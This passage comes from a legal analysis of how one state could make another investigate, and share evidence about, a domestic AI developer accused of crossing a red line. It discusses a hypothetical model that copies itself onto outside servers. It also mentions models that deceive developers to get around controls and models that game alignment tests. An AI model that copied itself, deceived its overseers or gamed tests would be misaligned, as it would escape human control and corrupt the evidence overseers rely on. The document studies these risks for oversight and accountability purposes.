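Ukraine also claimed that Russia should have frozen the suspects' accounts, relying mainly on its notes from August 2014. The International Court of Justice rejected this claim. Freezing an account restricts what its owner can do with the money, so a state is obliged to do it only when there are "reasonable grounds to suspect" that the money is for terrorism. The notes described the armed groups' alleged attacks only vaguely and did not show that the donors knew their money would pay for such attacks.

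The donors' knowledge was hard to prove because the Court did not have enough evidence that the groups were notorious for terrorism. If it had, it could have inferred that donors knew what they were paying for. The Court added that one state's description of a group as "terrorist" is not enough on its own. By the same reasoning, Brazil could not rely on an official statement that a model was "uncontrolled" in place of evidence about the model.

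The claim that Russia should have referred suspects for prosecution failed for the same reason. Prosecution also requires reasonable grounds to suspect an offence, and it normally follows an investigation. The Court explained that each article of the treaty creates a separate duty, and the evidence needed to trigger it depends on the article's wording and the nature of the duty. Even within the article on freezing, a state must identify suspicious funds on less evidence than it needs to freeze them, and it may need still more to seize them.

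An AI treaty could use a similar scale. It could require a home state to order a developer to preserve its training records even when the evidence is fairly thin, since the order places little burden on the company and deleted records may be impossible to recover. An order to shut down a model that millions of people use would need much stronger evidence. With a single threshold for both orders, either products could be shut down over weak accusations, or developers could delete evidence while governments argued about whether the accusation was strong enough.

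Ukraine also claimed that Russia had breached its duty of legal assistance under Article 12, which obliges states to give each other "the greatest measure of assistance" in criminal investigations into terrorism financing. Of the 12 requests Ukraine submitted to the Court, only three were about raising funds. Two concerned members of the Russian parliament and the third the head of Russia's general staff. None of the three described the armed groups' attacks in any detail or indicated that the alleged funders knew what the money was for. The Court concluded that the requests had not triggered a duty to assist, so it did not decide whether Russia had been entitled to refuse them on grounds of sovereignty and security.

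Several judges thought this was too strict. *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Sebutinde* (2024) argued that a state asks for help because it does not yet have the details. She called the duties to investigate and to assist "two sides of the same coin" and would have applied a similar threshold to both. *Separate opinion of Judge Charlesworth* pointed out that helping with another state's investigation is normally much less work than opening one's own. She also thought Russia's unexplained delay of more than eight months would have been enough for a breach. *Separate Opinion of President Donoghue* (2024) likewise concluded that Russia had violated Article 12.

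Their criticism is persuasive because the majority gave reasons for applying the higher threshold to freezing and prosecution but hardly any for applying it to assistance. One possible justification is that assistance sends evidence about a person to a foreign government, while an investigation at home keeps it with that person's own authorities. This would matter a great deal for AI, given what a developer's files may contain. But the Court did not rely on this reason, which supports controlling what a state sends, not necessarily demanding more evidence before the state has to help.

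### The dissent on Article 9

Thirteen judges found a breach of Article 9 and two did not. One of the two was Bakhtiyar Tuzmukhamedov, a judge Russia had appointed for the case. Tuzmukhamedov (2024) argued in *Separate Opinion, Partly Concurring and Partly Dissenting, of Judge ad hoc Tuzmukhamedov* that Russia could not have breached a duty to help suppress terrorism financing if there had been no terrorism financing. He relied on the rule from *Bosnia v. Serbia* that a state breaches its duty to prevent genocide only if genocide occurs.

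This argument does not fit Article 9 well. The article covers people who are only "alleged" to have committed an offence, and nobody can know whether an allegation is true without investigating it. If innocence were a complete defence, a government could ignore every accusation and hope that the accuser never found proof. The majority also declined to apply the genocide rule to a separate article on co-operating to prevent terrorism financing, because a duty to co-operate in prevention is different from a duty to prevent. An AI treaty could use the same distinction so that a home state's duties do not depend on proof that a developer crossed the red line.

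Tuzmukhamedov also worried about abuse. He argued that the majority had set the threshold so low that Ukraine could meet it by naming people and giving their account details, without substantiating its claims. Governments could then use accusations of terrorism to persecute political opponents abroad. He warned that states would have to arrest their citizens and freeze their assets on the basis of "manifestly unsubstantiated allegations".

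The warning about arrests and frozen assets goes too far, because the majority had just held that the same notes did not oblige Russia to freeze anything. But the general concern is reasonable, and it applies to AI. A government could make a series of thinly supported accusations against a foreign competitor of its own AI companies, hoping to slow the competitor down or learn something about its technology. Even an investigation that clears a developer takes up its time and may frighten customers. The Court left states some protection by excluding unsubstantiated allegations, but it said little about how to distinguish them from merely incomplete ones.

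Tuzmukhamedov's best point was that Ukraine, according to him, never answered Russia's requests for more data. Russia first asked about two months after the August notes and asked again in July 2015. He considered these requests a form of investigation. He also estimated that Russia had provided information on most of the 19 people in the three notes and had been unable to find or identify only about five. The majority answered that Russia had not specified what it needed. That criticism is fair, but an accuser that ignores follow-up questions weakens its own case, and another court might be less forgiving of Ukraine's silence.

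Ukraine won only a declaration that Russia had breached Article 9 and still had to investigate sufficiently substantiated allegations. The Court did not order compensation. In the case note *Application of the International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing*, Mälksoo (2024) called the ruling cautious overall and suggested that the judges may have feared that the Court would lose prestige if Russia ignored a harsher one. The Russian foreign ministry presented the outcome as a victory.

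The delay was probably as damaging as the weak remedy. Ukraine sent its first note in August 2014, filed its case in January 2017 and received judgment in January 2024. An AI developer might replace its models many times in nine years. A duty to investigate would do little for Brazil if the only way to enforce it took that long. So its main practical value might be to give Brazil a clear legal basis for pressing Japan while the evidence still exists.

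### Fishing boats and a warship

The law of the sea imposes a similar duty on a ship's flag state, the state where the ship is registered. Under Article 94 of the Convention on the Law of the Sea, a state with clear grounds to believe that the flag state is not properly controlling the ship may report the facts to the flag state, which must then investigate and, if appropriate, remedy the situation.

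In 2015, a commission of seven West African countries obtained an advisory opinion on what this meant for illegal fishing. Most of the region's fisheries were already fully exploited or over-exploited (Stephens, 2015, *ITLOS Advisory Opinion*). ITLOS (2015) stated that when one of those countries reports that a foreign vessel has fished illegally in its waters, the vessel's flag state must investigate and tell that country what action it has taken. As with seabed mining, the state is liable only for its own lack of diligence.

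A ship's registration resembles a company's incorporation because both give a state legal power over a private business that may be operating far away. The opinion helps Brazil because the tribunal treated a report from the affected state as enough to require an investigation, without asking it to prove a violation first. But the coastal state can often photograph the boat, record its position or board it, while the accuser in an AI case may have no comparable evidence. States also accepted flag-state duties when they joined the convention, and no equivalent treaty makes a state answer for the AI companies on its register.

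The *Alabama* arbitration is closer to an AI case in some ways, because the dangerous product was still under construction when the warnings began. During the American Civil War, the Confederate states ordered the warship *Alabama* from a private shipyard at Birkenhead, near Liverpool. The US consul in Liverpool collected evidence of the ship's purpose. On 23 June 1862, the American minister in London sent this evidence to the British foreign secretary and asked Britain either to stop the ship or to establish that its purpose was not hostile.

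The ship sailed in late July, took on weapons in the Azores and attacked American merchant ships as the *Alabama*. In 1872, five arbitrators in Geneva held that Britain had failed to use due diligence. According to *The Geneva Award in the “Alabama” Claims*, Britain had failed to act despite the "warnings and official representations" of American diplomats. Britain eventually ordered officials to detain the ship, but the order came too late. The arbitrators awarded the United States $15.5 million in gold for the damage done by the *Alabama* and other cruisers, as *Alabama Claims* records.

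Britain had to pay because it had received good information while it could still have stopped the ship and had not acted on it in time. This was so even though Britain had not built the ship and the arbitrators did not treat the shipyard's work as Britain's own. Brazil would make roughly the same argument against Japan if it had warned Japan about a dangerous model before the developer released it. Timing would matter even more in that case, because published model weights can spread around the world within hours and no government can recall them.

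However, a treaty of 1871 bound the arbitrators to apply three rules on the duties of neutral states, according to the award as printed in The Gazette, Britain's official newspaper. They therefore did not have to decide what customary law required. One rule required due diligence to prevent the equipping of a ship that a government had "reasonable ground to believe" was meant for war against a friendly power. The *Alabama* award is an early example of a state paying for its slow response to a warning, but Britain had agreed in advance to be judged by these rules, without conceding that they had been the law in 1862.

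### Four accusations against an AI developer

Suppose Japan had accepted a duty for AI worded like Article 9. Whether Brazil's accusation triggered it would depend mostly on how specific the accusation was and whether Japanese officials could check it.

A rumour would not oblige the home state to investigate. If someone posted anonymously that "a big Tokyo lab" had a model that could escape, and Brazil forwarded the post without adding details, Japan would have no specific model, date or test to examine. The Court excluded unsubstantiated allegations of this kind. A careful regulator might still ask the company about it, since a phone call takes little effort. Several independent rumours about the same model would deserve more attention, particularly if researchers had already found the same behaviour in similar systems.

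Model outputs are better evidence if other people can reproduce them. Brazilian researchers might run a released model on isolated computers and find that it copied itself to a second machine in nine of thirty trials. If they sent Japan the model version, the instructions, the settings and the logs, Japanese officials could repeat the experiment without relying on Brazil's word. Such evidence should comfortably meet a low threshold. If Brazil had only a conversation in which the model generated a statement that it had copied itself, the evidence would be little better than a rumour, because language models often produce false statements, including about themselves.

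Tests of a released model do not show what the company knew, but Japan could not refuse to investigate for that reason, since an investigation should establish such facts. Japan might, however, be justified in not ordering the company to withdraw the model immediately.

A whistleblower might give Brazil an internal test report, a list of the managers who received it and messages in which they decided to continue training. This evidence would be at least as detailed as Ukraine's notes, and it would be directly about the forbidden conduct. Japan could object that the documents might be forged or taken out of context, but it could probably find out by comparing them with the company's own records, which Brazil could not do. Reasonable doubt about authenticity would therefore justify starting with that comparison, but not refusing to investigate. Brazil would have to describe the documents precisely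 enough for Japan to find the originals, and it might have to remove details that identified the employee.

An incident report would usually be the strongest trigger. The developer might report that a model had copied itself outside its test environment, or a Brazilian hospital might find an unauthorised copy on its servers. In either case an incident would have occurred, as in *Corfu Channel*, and Brazil could ask Japan for an explanation even without a treaty like the one on terrorism financing. Brazil would still have to show that customary law covers the harm. If the report came from the developer, Japan should not need a letter from Brazil before acting. The Court accepted in 2024 that credible information from any source could trigger Article 9, and a company's admission against its own interests is highly credible.

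These categories can overlap, and their order is not fixed. A vague incident report that mentions only "unexpected behaviour" may be less useful than a precise set of test results. An accuser should identify the system, explain which part of the red line the system allegedly crossed, attach any evidence that others can check, and state what the accuser does not know. It should also ask Japan to preserve the relevant records, because a company may delete logs or overwrite an old version of a model in the ordinary course of business.

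### What the inquiry would include

Once an accusation met the threshold, Japan would first have to secure the evidence. Russia usually took one or two months to answer legal requests. That might be acceptable for a final reply about a bank account, but it would be too slow for an order to keep server logs that a company deletes after thirty days. Japan's power to make such an order would depend on its own legislation.

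Investigators would then have to examine the version of the model that Brazil had complained about, because the company might have changed the model since. They would also need the company's earlier test results and an explanation from the people who ran the tests. A government that forwarded Brazil's letter to the company and sent back its denial would hardly have carried out a "meaningful investigation". The government would have to address each serious allegation, since Russia's answers about two suspects did not excuse its failure to find the others.

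It is less clear that international law would require independent investigators. Common sense suggests they should not work for the developer, or for a ministry paying for the model. But Article 9 only requires a state to follow its ordinary procedures for serious crimes. That standard works for terrorism financing because the treaty also obliges states to criminalise it. If crossing an AI red line were not a crime in Japan, Japan might have no ordinary procedure to follow, and Brazil would have no obvious standard by which to criticise it.

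Human rights law is more demanding. The European Court of Human Rights expects an investigation into a killing by police to be prompt and independent of the officers involved, and to involve the victim's family to some extent. But states owe such investigations to people, not to a foreign government worried about a company. In the same case against Russia, Ukraine also made a human rights claim that Russia had failed to investigate alleged racial discrimination in Crimea, which the International Court of Justice found unsubstantiated. Brazil could cite these standards as examples of a good inquiry, but it could not assume that Japan owed it one on the same terms.

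Without a treaty, Brazil's position would be much weaker, because the low threshold and the duty to report results promptly both come from Article 9. Customary law includes the more general duty to explain from *Corfu Channel*, and due diligence where it applies. If due diligence covers the risk, Japan probably could not ignore a specific and credible warning, because a government that does not try to check one is not taking all appropriate measures. But Japan would have much more freedom to decide how to investigate, how long to take and how much to tell Brazil afterwards.

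## What evidence home states can compel from AI developers

A government can share only the evidence it already holds or can compel a developer to produce. If Brazil complained to Japan about a Japanese developer, Japanese officials would need a law that let them inspect the developer's records, and the developer would need to have kept the relevant ones. Several governments have made rules for AI developers since 2023, but under many of those rules officials receive only reports that the company writes itself.

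### The files an investigator would want

Brazil alleges that the model can copy itself without permission, so access to the model would provide the most direct evidence. Developers save many intermediate versions during training and often add restrictions before release, so investigators would have to ask for the right version.

Training records would show what data and tasks the company used, and perhaps whether it rewarded the model for behaviour close to self-copying. Compute logs record which machines ran which jobs and for how long. They could prove that a large training run took place in March, or that a process started on a server without an employee launching it, but they would not show what the model had learned.

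Compute logs may be easier for an accuser to get than other records, because the data centre in Iceland would probably have its own copy. *From Compute to Coercion* makes a case for regulating such providers. A state that owes due diligence could meet part of that duty by requiring providers to identify customers, preserve records and report defined kinds of high-risk activity. Iceland could impose these rules even if Japan did nothing.

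The company's evaluation results would show whether it had tested for self-copying and what it found. Incident reports would cover events outside testing. Internal risk assessments are probably the best evidence of what managers knew. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, has sections on how the company monitors its staff's use of its models, how it secures model weights and how far the report covers unreleased models.

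A risk assessment is partly an argument, and some of the evidence for it may be weak. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI, cited research showing that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from surveys like one Anthropic had relied on. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies do not yet make standardised safety claims that outsiders could confirm or refute. She adds that a model may do well on alignment tests because training taught it to game them. Japan could therefore obtain every test result and still not know whether the model was safe. However, a red line on self-copying would be easier to check than one on "loss of control".

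### Access up to the weights in the European Union

The European Commission has the most detailed powers. It could use them against providers of general-purpose AI models from 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). According to the Commission's *Article 91* page, it can ask a provider for the documentation that the EU AI Act requires and any further information it needs to check compliance. Each request must set a deadline.

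Under *Article 92*, the European Commission's AI Office can test the model if the documents are not enough or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk. In July, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) added detailed rules. Evaluators may ask for source code, model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and any level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators did. When it appoints outside experts, it must check whether they have had contracts with the provider in at least the previous 12 months.

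If there is an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage, the European Commission can order interim measures before opening formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. Under its *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently withholds documents or access up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

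These powers also cover developers based outside the EU, because the rules apply to anyone who places a model on the EU market, as the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains. If the Japanese developer sells its model in Europe, the Commission may be able to obtain evidence that Japan never requested. Brazil could then seek evidence from the Commission as well as from Japan. Under Article 78(5), in the text published by the Future of Life Institute, the Commission may exchange confidential information with foreign regulators where necessary, but only if they have a confidentiality arrangement with it.

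Brazil could not make the Commission start an evaluation, though. The Act has a complaint procedure for businesses that build products on a general-purpose model, but not for foreign governments. The systemic risk must also exist "at Union level", so a danger confined to Brazil would not qualify. The Commission probably could not evaluate a model still in research and development either, because the Act exempts such models until the company places them on the market. It might still find references to such a model in documents about a related product.

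The arrangement also splits responsibility inside Europe. If the developer were French, the Commission would hold the powers over its general-purpose models, and the French government might have very little in its own files.

### Incident reports in California and New York

California's law matters more than most national laws because so many leading developers are based in the state. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the office regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

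The definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If a Californian model copied itself onto a hospital's servers in Brazil without hurting or deceiving anyone, the developer would apparently have no duty to report it, even though the model had crossed the red line in Brazil's complaint.

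The office also receives the company's summary of a risk assessment, not the assessment itself. SB 53 does not empower the office to demand training records, enter a building or test a model. The state's Attorney General could seek more with a subpoena or in a lawsuit, but would need to suspect a violation of California law. SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so a developer that reaches the same capabilities with fewer operations would not be covered.

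SB 53 prohibits a developer from retaliating against an employee responsible for managing safety risks who has reasonable cause to report a serious danger to the Attorney General or a federal authority. The protection does not cover reports to foreign governments, so an employee who wrote directly to the Brazilian government could not rely on it.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act borrows most of California's definitions, including the narrow definition of an incident. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the amended version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, developers must report an incident within 72 hours, a period that can start as soon as they have reason to believe one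 has occurred. California allows 15 days from discovery. A new office in New York's financial regulator can also make rules that require more information, which could eventually fill some of the gaps.

The two laws also differ on who may see the reports. California's law lists the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. New York's office has discretion to send reports to "other governmental entities", a term the law does not define. Brazil could argue that it qualifies, but a New York court would probably assume that the legislature meant American entities.

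### Washington, London and Beijing

In October 2023, President Joe Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute, to require developers of the largest AI models to report their training plans and safety test results to the US federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Congress does not appear to have replaced the duty by late 2026. That October, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, was still discussing a leaked Anthropic draft of a federal bill. He doubted that the bill was clearly better than no law, because it would override so much state legislation. President Trump had also signed an executive order against state AI regulation days before Hochul signed the original RAISE Act, according to the National Law Review.

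Federal testing has instead relied on agreements, such as those OpenAI and Anthropic made in August 2024 to give a US government institute access to major new models before and after release. The UK's AI Security Institute also tests models by agreement, and Parliament does not appear to have given it the power to require testing. British regulators can compel evidence for narrower purposes. For instance, the Information Commissioner can demand it in cases involving personal data.

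Chinese officials have broad powers to compel evidence from AI developers. The 2023 interim measures on generative AI require providers of services to the public that could influence opinion to undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms. Regulators may inspect any provider the measures cover and require it to explain its training data and how its algorithms work. The measures exempt companies that develop models without offering them to the public in China. Under the 2021 Data Security Law, the police and state security services can still demand data from these companies when investigating crimes or threats to national security.

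| Jurisdiction | What officials can obtain | Deadline | Main penalty | Sharing with a foreign state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Documents, information and model access, including weights | Set in each request | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Possible with regulators that have a confidentiality arrangement |
| California | Incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk assessments | 15 days for incidents, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life; summaries usually every three months | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | No provision for it |
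| New York, from January 2027 | Much the same as California, plus anything new rules add | 72 hours for incidents, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life; summaries usually every three months | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation, for large developers only | "Other governmental entities", which may not include foreign ones |
| US federal government | Whatever developers agree to provide | Set by agreement | None | Depends on the agreement |
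| China | Algorithm filings, explanations of training data and technical help | 10 working days after launch for the filing; as little as four hours, or less, for serious network incidents | Warnings, suspension of the service, or fines under other laws | Companies need official approval to give data to foreign courts or police |
| United Kingdom | Whatever developers agree to provide | Set by agreement | None | Depends on the agreement |

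The availability of Brazil's six kinds of evidence therefore varies widely. The Commission can ask for all six once a model is on the EU market. California and New York would receive some incident reports and summaries, but none of the underlying records. No government in the table has a rule specifically on compute logs, although the Commission and the Chinese authorities could probably obtain them under their general powers.

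### When the public version is not enough

Japan could be misled if it read only what the developer has published, as METR's work on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's claim that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. They worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but made no redactions.

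The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because its models had limited capabilities. They had less confidence in the safeguards. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to conclude that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An official who read only the public version could have agreed with them about the overall risk but overrated the monitoring. That mistake would matter in a claim of neglect, which may depend on whether the government should have noticed weak safeguards.

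A second disagreement concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In the public report, Anthropic wrote that the speedup had not yet reached a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and although it thought this more likely too high than too low, it considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. If states ever drew a red line at a doubling of research speed, Anthropic would seem not to have crossed it according to the public report, but the private version would leave that uncertain.

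By November, METR had access to much more non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

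METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. Disclosing this much seems a sensible minimum for a government inquiry too. Then, if Japan sent Brazil a conclusion without its evidence, Brazil would at least know what kind of material was missing and how much the conclusion depended on it.

Under SB 53, a developer that redacts a published safety document must describe and justify the redaction where it can, and keep the full text for five years. But the law does not require the developer to give that text to the Office of Emergency Services on request, so the evidence may be preserved without any official having read it.

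### Constitutional rights and trade secrets

A government with a suitable statute must still respect the company's rights. In the United States, a developer might argue that a mandatory risk report violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked a California requirement that online businesses write reports on how their services might expose children to harmful content, because it made them give opinions on what content might harm children. The argument would be weaker against a report on whether a model can copy itself, which is more factual. A careful government would still ask for existing records before demanding new opinions.

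The Fourth Amendment restricts searches of business premises. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner refuses to let them in. They can get one with less evidence than the police need for a criminal search. The rule would delay an inspection of an AI developer by days rather than prevent it. However, a company could delete many records in that time unless it was already under an order to preserve them.

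The privilege against self-incrimination protects people more than companies. American corporations have no Fifth Amendment privilege, so they cannot withhold records on the grounds that they are incriminating. An individual engineer can refuse to give incriminating testimony. European companies have somewhat more protection. In *Orkem* (1989), a competition case, the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission could demand incriminating documents but could not make a company admit an infringement. If the same approach applied to AI, investigators might get all of a developer's logs but no explanation from the people who understood them.

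Companies' most common objection to disclosure will probably be trade secrecy, and they have a real interest to protect. An article on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticises the AI Act for failing to distinguish public disclosure from confidential disclosure to a regulator. Publication can let competitors copy a system, while a regulator has a legal duty to keep the material secret. On that view, the home state can protect trade secrets by controlling who reads a file, so secrecy is a poor reason to withhold the file from the state altogether.

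The Commission's procedural rules for AI cases already work roughly this way. When a company facing a fine needs to see evidence that contains another firm's secrets, the Commission can let a few named outside lawyers and experts read the unredacted documents, but they may not show them to their client.

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court treated a pesticide maker's trade secrets as property. The government could collect them, but might have to pay compensation if it disclosed them after promising confidentiality. A home state that expects to share a developer's records abroad should therefore avoid promising the developer that it will never do so.

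### Domestic law as an excuse

If Japan owed Brazil an investigation, it could not excuse itself by replying that it would like to investigate but had no power to do so under its own law. Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars a state from invoking its internal law to justify failing to perform a treaty. The International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility apply the same principle to international obligations generally.

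*Belgium v. Senegal* (2012) is probably the closest case. Hissène Habré, a former president of Chad, was living in Senegal, and Belgium accused him of torture. The Convention against Torture obliged Senegal to make a preliminary inquiry and then either prosecute or extradite him. Senegalese courts had decided that they lacked jurisdiction because the legislature had not passed the necessary law, which it did only in 2007. The International Court of Justice held that Senegal could not rely on either the court decisions or the missing legislation. It found that Senegal had breached its duties to inquire and to submit the case for prosecution.

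Federal states cannot excuse a breach of international law by blaming their regional governments. In *LaGrand*, a dispute between Germany and the United States over an execution, the International Court of Justice stated in 1999 that the governor of Arizona had to act in line with the international undertakings of the United States. If a treaty required the United States to produce an incident report held by California, the federal government could not excuse a failure to produce it by saying that the state had it. An EU member state would probably face a similar problem if an EU institution held the report.

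The rule is limited because states can write domestic law into the obligation itself. Article 9 of the terrorism financing treaty does so, and the Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state take account of its constitutional rules on searches and property when it gives inspectors access in a challenge inspection. A government that relies on such a clause is arguing that it has complied with the treaty, so it does not need to excuse a breach.

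The rule also does not guarantee access to evidence. In 2004, the International Court of Justice ordered the United States to review the convictions of 51 Mexicans. The US Supreme Court decided in 2008 that this judgment was not directly enforceable in American courts, and Texas executed one of the men. The International Court later found that the execution had violated its order. Brazil could similarly win its argument about domestic law and still never obtain the training records.

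### Whether having no power to inspect is a breach

Senegal had accepted specific duties under a treaty. Without such a treaty, Brazil would have to rely on the national rules and enforcement that due diligence requires, assuming that the duty covers AI. The arbitrators in the *Alabama* case rejected Britain's plea that its law gave it too little power to act. A government would be making much the same plea if it said it could only request evidence from developers, not compel it.

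Japan comes close to that description. Its AI Promotion Act of 2025 requires companies to co-operate with the government and lets officials investigate harmful cases and issue guidance, but sets no penalty for refusing. Unless another statute applied, the developer in Brazil's complaint could refuse to open its files.

Japan could answer that due diligence lets each state choose its methods. Voluntary testing can give outsiders real access, as METR showed in a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Except where METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) noted otherwise, the companies redacted nothing else important to its conclusions. If Japanese officials had similar access, it would be hard to call Japan careless just for using an agreement instead of a statute.

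Relying on agreement is risky because an accusation changes the company's incentives. A developer that welcomes evaluators before a product launch may stop co-operating when another country accuses it of crossing a red line, just when the government most needs the evidence. A better test of diligence would be whether officials could get the evidence in time if the company objected. Purely voluntary arrangements would probably fail this test for the most dangerous models, although no court has applied it to AI.

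A home state could also claim that it had no reason to expect such a danger, but this defence is getting harder to make. California's legislators found in SB 53 that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks, including loss of control. An accuser could use that finding to show what American authorities knew by September 2025. It would then ask why they had accepted only summaries, when the European Commission had given itself access to weights and source code by summer 2026.

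One regulator's powers do not set a global standard, and governments need a reasonable time to legislate. A state with no AI industry hardly needs an inspectorate. Japan's position would depend on how long it had known of the danger and what it had done since. Its strongest defence would be that its officials had tested the model in question under an agreement that let them keep the results.

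## Whether the home state must share what it finds

Japan could investigate a complaint thoroughly and then tell Brazil only that it had looked into the matter and taken appropriate action. That might satisfy a duty to investigate, but Brazil would not have seen any evidence.

Even the terrorism financing treaty required Russia only to tell Ukraine the results of its inquiries. A separate article covered handing over evidence, and Ukraine lost its claim under that article. Brazil would need a rule that entitles it to see the test logs.

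### Warning a state at risk

The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on prevention come closest to a general duty to disclose. Article 8 requires a state whose assessment shows a risk of significant cross-border harm to notify the state likely to suffer it. The notifying state must also send the assessment and the available technical information behind it, then wait up to six months for a reply before authorising the activity. Article 12 requires the governments to exchange all available information relevant to preventing the harm while the activity is under way.

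These rules suit a dam or a chemical works, where the neighbour at risk is easy to identify. A self-copying model could spread to any country, so Japan might have to notify every country, or it could claim that no particular country was likely to be affected.

Article 11 is more useful to an accusing state. A state that has received no notice but has reasonable grounds to think it is at risk can request notice, with a documented explanation of those grounds. If the other state thinks it owes no notice, it must give documented reasons within a reasonable time, so a two-line denial would not be enough. If the requesting state is still dissatisfied, the other state must consult with it.

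The main exception, in Article 14, allows a state to withhold data that are vital to its national security or to protecting industrial secrets, or that concern intellectual property. But it must still co-operate in good faith and provide as much information as possible under the circumstances.

Much of a developer's file would fall within this exception, including the model's weights and the company's training methods, but withholding everything would be harder to justify. A statement that the model copied itself in nine of thirty trials gives a competitor little help in building such a model, so Japan could remove the training method from a report and leave in the result. Some results are themselves sensitive. For example, rivals could learn which methods are worth copying from precise measurements of how far AI speeds up a company's research.

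At least at first, Japan would decide for itself what to withhold. If the two governments could not agree within six months on how to settle their dispute, either could demand an impartial fact-finding commission under Article 19. Both governments would have to consider the commission's report in good faith but would not have to accept it.

The articles are not a treaty, and the UN General Assembly only took note of them, according to Pemmaraju (2023), in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*. They cover only physical harm from activities that international law does not prohibit. Pemmaraju, who was the Commission's special rapporteur on the subject, recounts a 1996 discussion about damage to areas beyond any state's control, in which breaches of agreed prohibitions were understood to belong to the law of state responsibility. An international ban on self-copying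 models could therefore take them outside the articles that require states to share information about dangerous activities. Brazil could reasonably reply that a government should not owe less information about a forbidden activity than about a permitted one, but it would be arguing by analogy.

The Commission also took a long time to decide what should happen if a state failed to share information. An outline from the early 1980s included a duty to inform, but failure to take a required step would "not in itself give rise to any right of action". Pemmaraju reports that the next rapporteur, Julio Barbosa, proposed deleting that sentence but would still have allowed redress only if harm resulted. He also proposed presuming that a state knew the risks of activities on its territory unless evidence showed otherwise. This did not satisfy developing countries that hosted foreign companies' plants,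 and the example in the debate was the disaster at Union Carbide's chemical plant in Bhopal, India. Iceland could make a similar objection about a data centre if the Japanese developer had never told it what the model could do.

Customary law supports part of Article 8, because the duty to notify and consult in the Costa Rica–Nicaragua judgment does not depend on a treaty. But Costa Rica had not made a proper assessment, so the Court did not decide whether it had also breached the duty to notify. A government that investigates poorly may therefore have less to disclose than one that investigates well, although the poor investigation may itself be a breach.

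### Assistance between prosecutors

If Brazil were investigating a crime, it could use mutual legal assistance, the treaty procedure by which one state asks another to gather evidence for a criminal case. Brazil could request specified documents, witness interviews or a search. Requests usually pass between central authorities, such as justice ministries, and the evidence goes to the prosecutors or judges handling the case.

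Brazil would first need to suspect an offence under its own law. An unauthorised copy of a model on a hospital's servers might qualify as a computer offence, but crossing an AI red line would qualify only if the Brazilian legislature had made it a crime. Many treaties also restrict use of the evidence to the case named in the request, so Brazil's foreign ministry might need Japan's permission before using it in a claim against Japan.

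Brazil and Japan are parties to the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention on Cybercrime. Article 29 would let Brazil ask Japan to have specified computer data preserved for at least 60 days while Brazil prepared a full request. This could stop the developer from deleting the logs, but it would not let Brazilian prosecutors see them. Iceland is also a party, so Brazil could send it a similar request about records in the data centre.

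These treaties usually let a state refuse to help if it considers that helping would harm its sovereignty, security, public order or other essential interests. The International Court of Justice examined such a clause in *Djibouti v. France* (2008), where Djibouti sought almost exactly what Brazil would want, the complete file of another country's investigation. The file concerned the death of Bernard Borrel, a French judge who died in Djibouti in 1995 while working there as an adviser. The French investigating judge refused to share it because it contained intelligence material.

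The Court held that France had to deal with the request under its own procedures but had not guaranteed that Djibouti would get the file. France had to use the security exception in good faith, and the judge's reasons for refusing fell within it. France later explained that it could not send part of the file because there was intelligence material throughout.

The Court still found that France had breached the treaty, which required reasons for any refusal, because France had given Djibouti none. It considered that finding sufficient redress and did not order France to hand over the file. A duty to give reasons can therefore be enforceable even when the evidence remains secret, and the accuser may be able to use the reasons to decide whether to ask for a smaller set of documents.

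### The French request over X and Grok

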